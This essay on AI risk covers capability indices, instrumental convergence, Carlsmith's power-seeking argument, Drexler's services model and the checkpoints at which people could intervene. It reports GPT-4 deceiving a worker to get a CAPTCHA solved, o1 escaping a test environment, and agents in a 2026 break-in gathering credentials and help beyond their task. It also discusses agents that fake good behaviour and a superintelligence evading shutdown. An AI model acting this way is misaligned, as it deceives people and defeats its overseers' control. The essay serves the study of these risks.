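
For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On WeirdML, α(C − D) is 0.08 × 4.6, or about 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%. On ARC-AGI, it is about 0.97, which gives 72%.

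The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. Gregory Lewis compares the index to IQ in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Equal steps on the ECI need not be equal gains in capability, just as going from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not increase intelligence by the same amount as going from 115 to 130.

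The single number fits the data fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted an early version to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. The number also closely tracked a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. But Ho and colleagues admit that no single number really captures a model's capability, and say they chose one for simplicity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a software benchmark, while several Claude models did worse on one that uses images.

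An average can also hide large differences. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists an ECI of 152 for that model and 151 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, but Claude Opus 4.5 solves 14% of the chess puzzles and GPT-5 Pro solves 48%. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A low score is therefore no evidence that a narrow system is safe. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a different method of evaluation, argues that average scores suited specialized models, when the test resembled the job. People now use one general-purpose model for a growing range of jobs.

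The best models' scores have climbed quickly. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 (90% interval 159 to 166) in June 2026. In November 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The top score has risen by 14 points a year, about twice the earlier pace, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Some of the gain may come from the way Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, has moved from 150 to 152 although the model did not change.

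### Uneven models and the results of 2026

Skeptics sometimes argue that LLMs are too uneven to be a danger to humanity. Overpowering everyone would take planning, secrecy, engineering and persuasion, and a bad mistake in any of them could expose the plan. A five-step plan would succeed only about a third of the time if the system managed each step 80% of the time.

This is a reasonable argument about any particular system, but it is less reassuring than it looks because a system may get more than one attempt and can find someone else to do what it does badly. Schneider mentions a case in which GPT-4 hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and claimed to be visually impaired.

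An uneven system can still achieve a great deal in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to have found it. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

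These results show that LLMs can do more than repeat what people have already worked out, but not that the same models could run a country or win a war. A mathematician can check a proof, and a failed attempt does little harm, whereas a general who misjudges an enemy may not get to try again.

Agents have also advanced, but less evenly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still fails about 19 in 20 attempts at the tax assignments. Those failures would matter a great deal to an accounting firm, but they would not have protected Hugging Face, because breaking into a server does not require skill at preparing taxes.

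Defenders can rely on a gap in an AI system's abilities only if they find it before they need it. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest Go programs by using a trick that another computer program had discovered. The Go program had been beating people for years without anyone noticing the weakness.

### Forecasting and persuasion

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple software. The second was the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that chess rewards fast calculation, which people do poorly, while much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, so greater intelligence cannot help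 much if people are already close to the limit of what is possible.

The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should lie at the human level. In the 1980s, professional pundits might have seemed the best forecasters available. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and methods that combined many people's forecasts later did better still. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the best performance so far for the limit. The project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may be closer to its limit than most skills are.

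So far the forecasting prediction has the better record of the two. The Forecasting Research Institute compares people and LLMs using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best LLM, GPT-4.5. Extending the trend, it expected LLMs to match superforecasters around November 2026, though possibly as late as January 2028.

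GPT-4.5 has an ECI of only 138, so its result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not clearly pull ahead, so a tie would not refute them.

Evidence against their prediction about persuasion appeared sooner. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to steer their answers in an online chat. The persuader was either a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. People who followed it to wrong answers lost money, so it had persuaded them to act against their own interests.

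The human persuaders had a financial incentive but were not trained professionals, and the sums were small. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized an earlier set of tests in which participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Persuading someone to change a quiz answer is very different from persuading a guard to open a laboratory. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay attacking their position, lists their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that events have falsified or soon will. The quiz supports that verdict for low-stakes persuasion, but the verdict on forecasting was premature in 2025.

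### A chess engine and a drug-discovery program

If narrow systems were safe, governments could ignore most AI and concentrate on general-purpose models. The chess engine seems to support the idea that narrow systems are safe. It beats every human player, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Making it a thousand times stronger would only make it better at chess.

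The engine is harmless, however, because all it can produce is a move on a board, not because it is limited to one field. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, showed that a narrow system for chemistry can be dangerous. The researchers worked with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company whose software proposes molecules that might become medicines and normally steers away from toxic ones. While preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including some known chemical weapons and many new compounds that it predicted to be highly toxic.

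Urbina and colleagues did not make any of the molecules, so the toxicity remained a prediction, and turning such a list into a weapon would still take a laboratory and skill. But the researchers were alarmed at how little effort the list had taken, and wrote that they had not previously thought of their work as a security risk. In October 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, held its first global conference on AI, in Morocco.

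General-purpose models have begun to do some of the work that the 2022 software left to people. In 2023 Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 looked up information, planned ordinary chemical reactions and ran them on laboratory robots. A program that proposes molecules mainly helps people who already know what to do with them, whereas a general-purpose model can explain the next step to someone who doesn't and, with the right equipment, may carry it out itself.

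### What generality adds

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a biological weapon with a model that is strong only in biology. It adds that the first society-wide disasters may well come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere. The Urbina study supports at least the first of these claims. A model's breadth adds little to the danger when the expert using it already has the other skills.

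Breadth matters more when the user is not an expert, or when no user directs each step. It lets one system connect tasks that would otherwise need several specialists, and work around its own weaknesses, as GPT-4 did with the CAPTCHA. Breadth also makes the possible harms hard to list in advance. Unlike a chess engine, a chatbot can help with more things than an inspector could foresee. If Epoch AI's deep explanation is even partly right, dangerous skills will sometimes appear in models that companies trained for something else.

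Transformer also says that losing control of AI depends on AGI, which it describes as AI that can do almost everything humans can. Given Schneider's savants, that bar seems too high. A system would need only the skills required to escape human control, perhaps hacking, planning and persuasion, and could still be bad at unrelated tasks such as preparing tax returns. On this view, it would be too late to start addressing the risk once AI matches people at almost everything.

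Broad ability does not by itself give a system a goal, and a model that can answer any question may still do nothing until somebody asks one. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that it does not give a system power either, since the people who run a model decide which tools and accounts it can reach. Somebody assessing one general-purpose system would therefore need to know what it can access and how well it does at different kinds of task, which an average score shows poorly. A regulator could infer from an ECI of 174 that a model is probably good at hacking, but would need a hacking test to find out how good.

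## A single power-seeking agent or many bounded services

Broad ability alone does not give a system a goal, so the main argument for treating AI as a single threat is about agents. According to this argument, almost any sufficiently capable agent would have a reason to take power from people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call this the Problem of Power-Seeking and review it as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. If it is sound, an agent that runs a power grid and an agent that trades shares could be dangerous for the same reason. The best-developed alternative comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who expects AI to reach superhuman ability as a collection of services that each do a limited job.

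### Why different goals might lead to the same behavior

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. An agent pursues an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. A robot that cares only about fetching coffee still has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Bostrom, following the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, listed five instrumental goals: staying in existence, keeping one's aims unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. All five would help an agent whether it wants to cure a disease or corner the market in tin.

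In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) suggests thinking of power as options. The more options an agent has, the more likely it is that one of them leads to the outcome it is pursuing. He distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary misalignment with the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. People might die, but humanity as a whole is in no danger. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

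Simple AI systems have already learned to use resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith notes that this was a very simple world, that the players may not have been planning in any real sense, and that nobody was trying to discourage the behavior.

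Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Developers will penalize visible power-seeking during training, and this might produce agents that never consider power-seeking plans. But he thinks this would be hard to arrange, because such an agent would have to understand that power would help it and still ignore that fact every time.

Critics also point out that most people don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith answers that most people have little chance of succeeding and face laws, rivals and their own consciences. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. An AI that could gain power that easily might take it.

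### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands fairly accurately what it would gain from having power over people. It need not outperform people at everything, so it could fall well short of superintelligence.

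He gives six premises about what will happen by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true, so multiplying down the column gives the probability that every premise up to that point is true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
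| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in this way and do serious harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

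Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls all these numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. People also dispute whether anyone should base decisions on such a number.

The breakdown is useful even to someone who distrusts the total, because it shows where people disagree. Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He gives the fifth only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control. A reader in 2026 might decide that the first two premises have come true, since companies are selling agents that plan over many steps and models that surpass experts at mathematics and some kinds of hacking. Setting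 those two to 100% and keeping the rest gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. The other four estimates would also need reconsidering, since Carlsmith chose them before anyone had seen such agents.

Carlsmith's argument treats AI as a single threat only in the sense that the systems share a way of failing, and it would not matter much which company or product failed first. His fifth premise allows many systems to push people out of power together. He does not assume that one machine will take over or that AI will improve itself explosively.

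### When one failure is enough

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In their view, a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough, even without many failures or a slow loss of influence.

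*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the book's website, also rejects the hope that developers can keep AI as a tool. It argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and so more like agents. One example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Companies are also deliberately making their models more agentic because customers want that.

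If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a good safety record across other systems is little reassurance. A navigation app can't seize power, so a million more apps that never tried would add nothing to the evidence. The record of capable agents is more relevant, but Carlsmith explains why it could also be misleading. An agent with long-term aims might behave well for years while people could still catch and correct it, then change its behavior once it had a better chance of succeeding.

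Suppose an inspector thinks a new agent is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be biding its time. A trustworthy agent would pass all the tests, and one that is biding its time might pass them all 95% of the time. If the agent passes, the inspector should raise the probability that it is trustworthy from 50% to only about 51%, which is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95).

The result in that example depends heavily on the 95% figure. If agents that want power are usually clumsy about it, many would fail the tests and a pass would be more informative. Carlsmith expects a good number of "warning shots", in which weaker systems try to gain power and fail, before anything catastrophic happens. A long record of increasingly capable agents that never tried would therefore be some evidence against power-seeking. The agents of 2026 don't have such a record after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the break-in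 also suggests that misbehaving agents don't always wait until they are sure to win.

### Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looks for gaps in the argument that AI poses an existential risk. She doesn't claim that they can't be filled. One of her main objections is that people use "goal-directed" to mean very different things.

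A utility maximizer, at one extreme, scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the best expected score. It has a reason to control almost everything, because almost anything might raise the score a little. This puts it in conflict even with agents whose goals are compatible with its own. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but they might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

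No physical system can be a perfect utility maximizer, because the calculations are too hard. Grace places real systems somewhere between a maximizer and a thermostat. A slightly better thermostat might also open the windows. A thermostat very near the maximizing end might renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a robot, far from that end, that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would never look for a strange new way to tidy and would have no tendency to become more single-minded.

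Companies have some reason to avoid building strongly maximizing agents, because an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal by every available means would be a bad product. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company in unforeseen ways. An AI could try to make Walmart profitable as a good manager would, by forecasting and planning, without inventing nanotechnology to control customers' brains.

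Some theorists expect agents to drift toward maximizing anyway, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful and a smart agent would repair them. Grace doubts that the repairs would always work. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, be indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. These preferences form a circle. If the agent notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, the circle remains, because it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, and now values bananas the same as pears.

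The philosopher Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" means different things for evolved creatures and for programs. Evolved creatures have lasting drives tied to self-preservation, while a program has a narrow target that depends on its context. An LLM, for example, does nothing until someone prompts it.

The best reply is that an agent can be dangerous while still far from a perfect maximizer. Grace says that people are close enough to perfect maximizers to be alarming. The market incentive she describes is also weaker than it seems, since a company bears only part of the harm its agents do, and she concedes that companies will probably build more goal-directed agents than would be best for society. Boudry's LLM stops sitting idle once a company puts it in a loop and leaves it running for days. When OpenAI's agents got stuck on their exercises in July 2026, they searched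 for unusual routes to the answer, which Grace's tidying robot would not do.

Grace also challenges the idea that an AI will cause a disaster unless it shares human values exactly. People differ in their values, and a future run according to another person's values might be acceptable. Human values therefore cover a region, and an AI whose values fell inside it would be no worse than a human ruler chosen at random. Even outside that region, incentives keep many badly motivated people in line. The values an AI learns therefore need to be close enough to those its developers intend, but not identical.

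Grace thinks it could be, because machine learning is good at copying complicated things. Yudkowsky once argued that value is fragile, using examples such as an AI that understands everything people want except that they get bored. It might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face looks wrong without a nose. Software that has learned from many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might.

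The comparison is limited because a missing nose is obvious, while nobody can yet examine a model and tell what its values are. A model also has to apply those values in situations unlike its training examples. Grace herself identifies the most serious exception, which is that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. In that case, *d* could be enormous. She also recalls seeing a generated face made of neon green goo. Such a rare failure is harmless in a face generator, but under Yudkowsky and Soares's assumptions, even one comparable failure in an AI's values would be too many.

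Another difficulty has more to do with developers than with learning. Grace imagines a world in which "we basically get what we trained for." OpenAI's investigation found that its training had rewarded some of the cheating that became more common before July, so a model may accurately learn what its training rewards and still behave in ways its developers didn't intend. Grace's argument shows that small errors need not be fatal, but developers would still have to know how large the errors are.

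### Drexler's services

Someone can accept all of instrumental convergence and still doubt that anyone needs to build the agents it applies to. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that researchers had pictured advanced AI as one mind with one set of aims because human minds were their only example of general intelligence. He proposes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which many systems each perform a bounded task and together can do anything that a general intelligence could. Some of these services develop new ones when a customer needs something that no existing service offers. Agents are one of many kinds of product in this model.

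Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), by Scott Alexander, uses Google Translate to explain the idea of bounded services. A superintelligent version might handle hundreds of languages and translate puns that baffle native speakers, but it would still be a translation app and would not want anything. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately. Alexander suggests that they could also build separate systems for writing, inventing and planning.

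Drexler also thinks AI will speed up AI research as researchers automate one task after another, such as designing a model or checking its results. Progress could become extremely fast without any program modifying itself, whereas in Bostrom's scenario an agent repeatedly rewrites itself, becoming smarter each time.

He sees several safety advantages in this arrangement:

- A developer can limit what each service knows, what it can spend and how long it runs.
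- Services can compete and criticize one another. One might propose a bridge design while another looks for weaknesses in it, and neither gains anything by helping the other.
- Learning can happen separately from acting. A fleet of self-driving cars can send its experience to a central laboratory, where engineers train an update and test it before any car uses it.

A collection of services does not necessarily behave like one large agent, even if each service pursues its own task rationally. A city full of shops does not have a single goal just because every shopkeeper wants to make money.

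Drexler does not claim that such a world would be safe. People could use the services to commit crimes, fight wars, make entertainment so addictive that it harms its users, or build the kind of agent that Bostrom fears. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that interacting services might start to act like an agent even though nobody designed them to. He hopes that by then people would have superhuman services to help them detect and contain a dangerous agent.

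Drexler's argument counts against Carlsmith's second premise. Carlsmith already gives that premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialized systems might do most of the work, and he says he would find it very reassuring if agents turned out not to be especially useful. A reader persuaded by Drexler might lower the premise's probability from 80% to 30%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, his overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to about 1.9%.

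### Why services might turn into agents

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks that such a world would not last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues against an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky held that tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but differ in the last step. A tool like Google Maps shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. On Karnofsky's view, developers can make a system much safer by leaving that final step to people.

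Gwern objects on economic grounds that people are slow. If a person's approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast trading program can at most double the overall speed. A rival that doesn't require approval can trade faster. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

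Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what data to study, what experiments to run and how long to think about a problem will learn more efficiently than one that passively receives its data. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse. He recognizes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The assumption matters for safety too, because July's agents had not learned when to stop.

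*Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool AI for the best plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge.

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on CAIS*, agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that surpasses people at nearly everything. But he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He also argues that many tasks do not divide neatly, and gives writing his comments as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he does not see how separate services for understanding, writing and safety research could have shared that work.

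Someone or something also has to coordinate the services. Ngo imagines a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI proposes or the way another carries it out. The company has no reason to keep the executive, and it may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. Carlsmith describes how such a system might work. One program generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system works toward making the company rich, even though no single program does.

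Carlsmith's example supports Drexler in one respect, because people could take over the legal and ethical check or inspect the plan before anyone acts on it. They could do neither with a single opaque agent. The dispute is about whether companies would keep these checks when removing them saved money.

Alexander ended his review undecided. He thought many tasks require general intelligence, including those with few past examples, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack. Drexler says systems for such tasks need not be agents, but Alexander was unsure. He also wondered whether developers will find agents easier to train than services, and whether they can keep separating thinking from acting. If services could do less than agents, he expected someone would eventually want an agent.

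Drexler restated his case in *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026. He accepts instrumental convergence for systems that act on lasting goals, but complains that many people apply it to any sufficiently intelligent system. Evolution made animals want to survive because animals that died early left fewer descendants, whereas developers adjust a model according to how well it performs tasks, not whether it survives. He compares this to breeding dogs and cattle for traits that people like. He recognizes that LLMs learn from text by people who want power and fear death, and may imitate them. But he worries more about systems that please people in harmful ways, as social media algorithms do when they maximize engagement.

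Drexler then argues that the two sides have unequal burdens of proof. Those who claim that capable AI must become dangerous have to show it for every possible design, whereas he needs only one design that is both capable and controllable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that danger follows from intelligence alone. It does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who ask what happens if anyone builds the dangerous kind, because showing that a safe design exists would not stop a careless company from building a dangerous one.

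After the release of GPT-4, Drexler wrote that his 2019 report was meant to add to concern about agents, not to reduce it. He thinks dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease in a world of AI services, perhaps unavoidably. He considers them one danger among several and argues that services give people more ways to deal with them, though people sometimes cite him as a reason to stop worrying about such agents.

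### How companies built and sold AI in 2026

By 2026 companies were building AI in a less modular way than Drexler had expected, but often selling it much as he had described. In Alexander's version of the services world, nobody could ask the program that runs election campaigns to design a rocket. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is a single model that does mathematics, solves puzzles, exploits software flaws and operates a computer. Drexler had already conceded after GPT-4 that LLMs seriously weakened his argument that putting everything into one system would be needlessly complicated. He also conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

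Still, a company runs a general model as many simultaneous copies with separate jobs, not as one enormous agent. One copy might translate a contract while another fixes a bug. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler describes such systems as fluid assemblies with no lasting entity at the center. Specialized programs for driving cars and studying proteins also remain in use. This fits his claim that a company can provide very broad abilities without giving any one program a permanent goal.

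Gwern's and Ngo's arguments have held up better on autonomy. Agents have become a major product, and customers want them to run unsupervised for long periods, so there is already pressure to remove people from the process in ordinary office software. Drexler prefers an arrangement in which some AIs draft plans, people choose among them, and other AIs carry out limited tasks under supervision. Any company can adopt this arrangement, but it takes more time, and a competitor may do without it.

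The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for both pictures. OpenAI had given each agent a bounded exercise, much like one of Drexler's services, and had not told any of them to gain power. They still gathered login credentials, internet access and help from other agents, because these were useful for passing the test. That is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it counts against the hope that a limited task is enough to keep behavior limited. But the agents were also separate systems that began to cooperate though their designers had not planned it, which is the risk Drexler had said needed further study. His remedy would have been tighter limits and independent monitoring, and OpenAI's findings suggest that both would have helped.

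### Could people step in before it is too late?

Even if somebody builds an agent that seeks power, it would still have to get that power, and people might stop it on the way. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints for intervention argument and trace it to several critics of the extinction warnings. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

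Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include people building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint that people encounter, they have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
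4. Therefore people can prevent an existential threat from superintelligent AI by making the right decisions at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues think most of these checkpoints come too late. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets instead of waiting for people to fund it, and hack into a weapons facility instead of asking for access. It would foresee an attempt to switch it off, and could copy itself to many places or become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

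They see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, but this assumes that people will recognize they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate to prevent it. Developers have failed to predict some of their models' new abilities, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Cooperation has a poor record too. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

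The criticism of the later checkpoints is strong if the AI is a superintelligence, but weaker for the systems in Carlsmith's argument, which may be brilliant at hacking and ordinary at everything else. Carlsmith stresses that seeking power is very different from getting it, and he lists what such a system might need, including computing power, money, secrecy and human helpers. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. A system that outperforms any single expert may still lose to a large organization with good technology, including AI that works properly.

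He also expects people to respond to failures. After a bad incident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or ban some kinds of automation. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and most scientists have avoided human cloning. But such responses take time, and Carlsmith worries that AI could improve too quickly for people to learn from one failure before the next. The warning must also reach somebody who can act on it, which did not happen at OpenAI between May and July 2026.

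## Whether danger lies in the model or in its use

After the Hugging Face break-in, anyone who assessed only OpenAI's model would have missed how much safer ChatGPT's normal software and instructions made it. People who favor case-by-case assessment therefore have to decide whether a case is the model, the system built on it, the deployment or the particular use. A deployment is the setting in which somebody makes a system available, including who may use it, for what purpose and under whose supervision. A use is one thing one person does with the system.

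### One email, four assessments

Suppose a company sells a program that uses an LLM to write marketing emails. A customer asks for a short, friendly message to an accountant named Dana, telling her that a deadline is today and that she should open a link.

- Someone assessing the model would ask whether it can write such a message convincingly, and whether it refuses. Any good LLM can write it, and nothing in the request gives it a reason to refuse.
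- Someone assessing the system would ask what the software adds. It might look up Dana's colleagues online to make the message more believable, or send ten thousand versions overnight.
- Someone assessing the deployment would ask who can get an account. The risk is lower if the company checks its customers' identities and investigates complaints than if anyone can sign up anonymously.
- Someone assessing the use would ask where the link goes. If it opens a furniture catalog, the email is an advertisement. If it opens a fake login page that steals Dana's password, the email is phishing.

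The message has the same wording whether it is an advertisement or a crime, and only the link differs. Nobody can check the link until the customer has chosen it. The company can limit bulk sending before it has any customers, but Dana's email provider has to scan the link when the message arrives.

Experts sometimes leave it unclear whether they have assessed a model or its use. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that something is safe enough for a stated purpose, about whether its AI could scheme against its developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company did not make clear whether "AI model" meant only the LLM or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The company also said the case covered "internal deployment" but did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what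 purposes and with what oversight.

An assessment can also go out of date even if the company that commissioned it changes nothing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many companies build on an LLM that another company maintains and may update at any time. The program that the email company tested in March could behave differently in April.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

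Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that people were assessing the wrong thing. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, appeared in the newsletter that now has that name. It is mainly about misuse, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The same output can serve a harmful purpose or a harmless one.
2. Which purpose it serves often depends on facts outside the conversation, such as what a link opens.
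3. The model does not have those facts, and a person with bad intentions can withhold them.
4. A model could therefore prevent the harmful uses only by refusing the harmless ones too.
5. So defenses against misuse belong mainly downstream, at the places where attackers use what the model produces.

Phishing is their clearest example. In small tests they ran, LLMs used public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. A developer could stop this inside the model only by making it refuse to write emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work better, and they also catch phishing emails that people write themselves.

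Disinformation is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading stories contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A propagandist could ask a perfectly honest model to summarize real news, then add misleading context by hand.

They extend the argument to biological weapons, arguing that most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary biology and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing the organism and spreading it. This example is weaker because a person working toward a weapon may need help with many steps, and their purpose is easier to infer from a long series of questions than from one email. Refusing also does much less harm to legitimate users, because far fewer people need help with dangerous pathogens than with emails.

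That cost matters more than whether the model has the full context. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm that answering a malicious request would cause, and *B* the benefit of answering a legitimate one. Refusing is better on average if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

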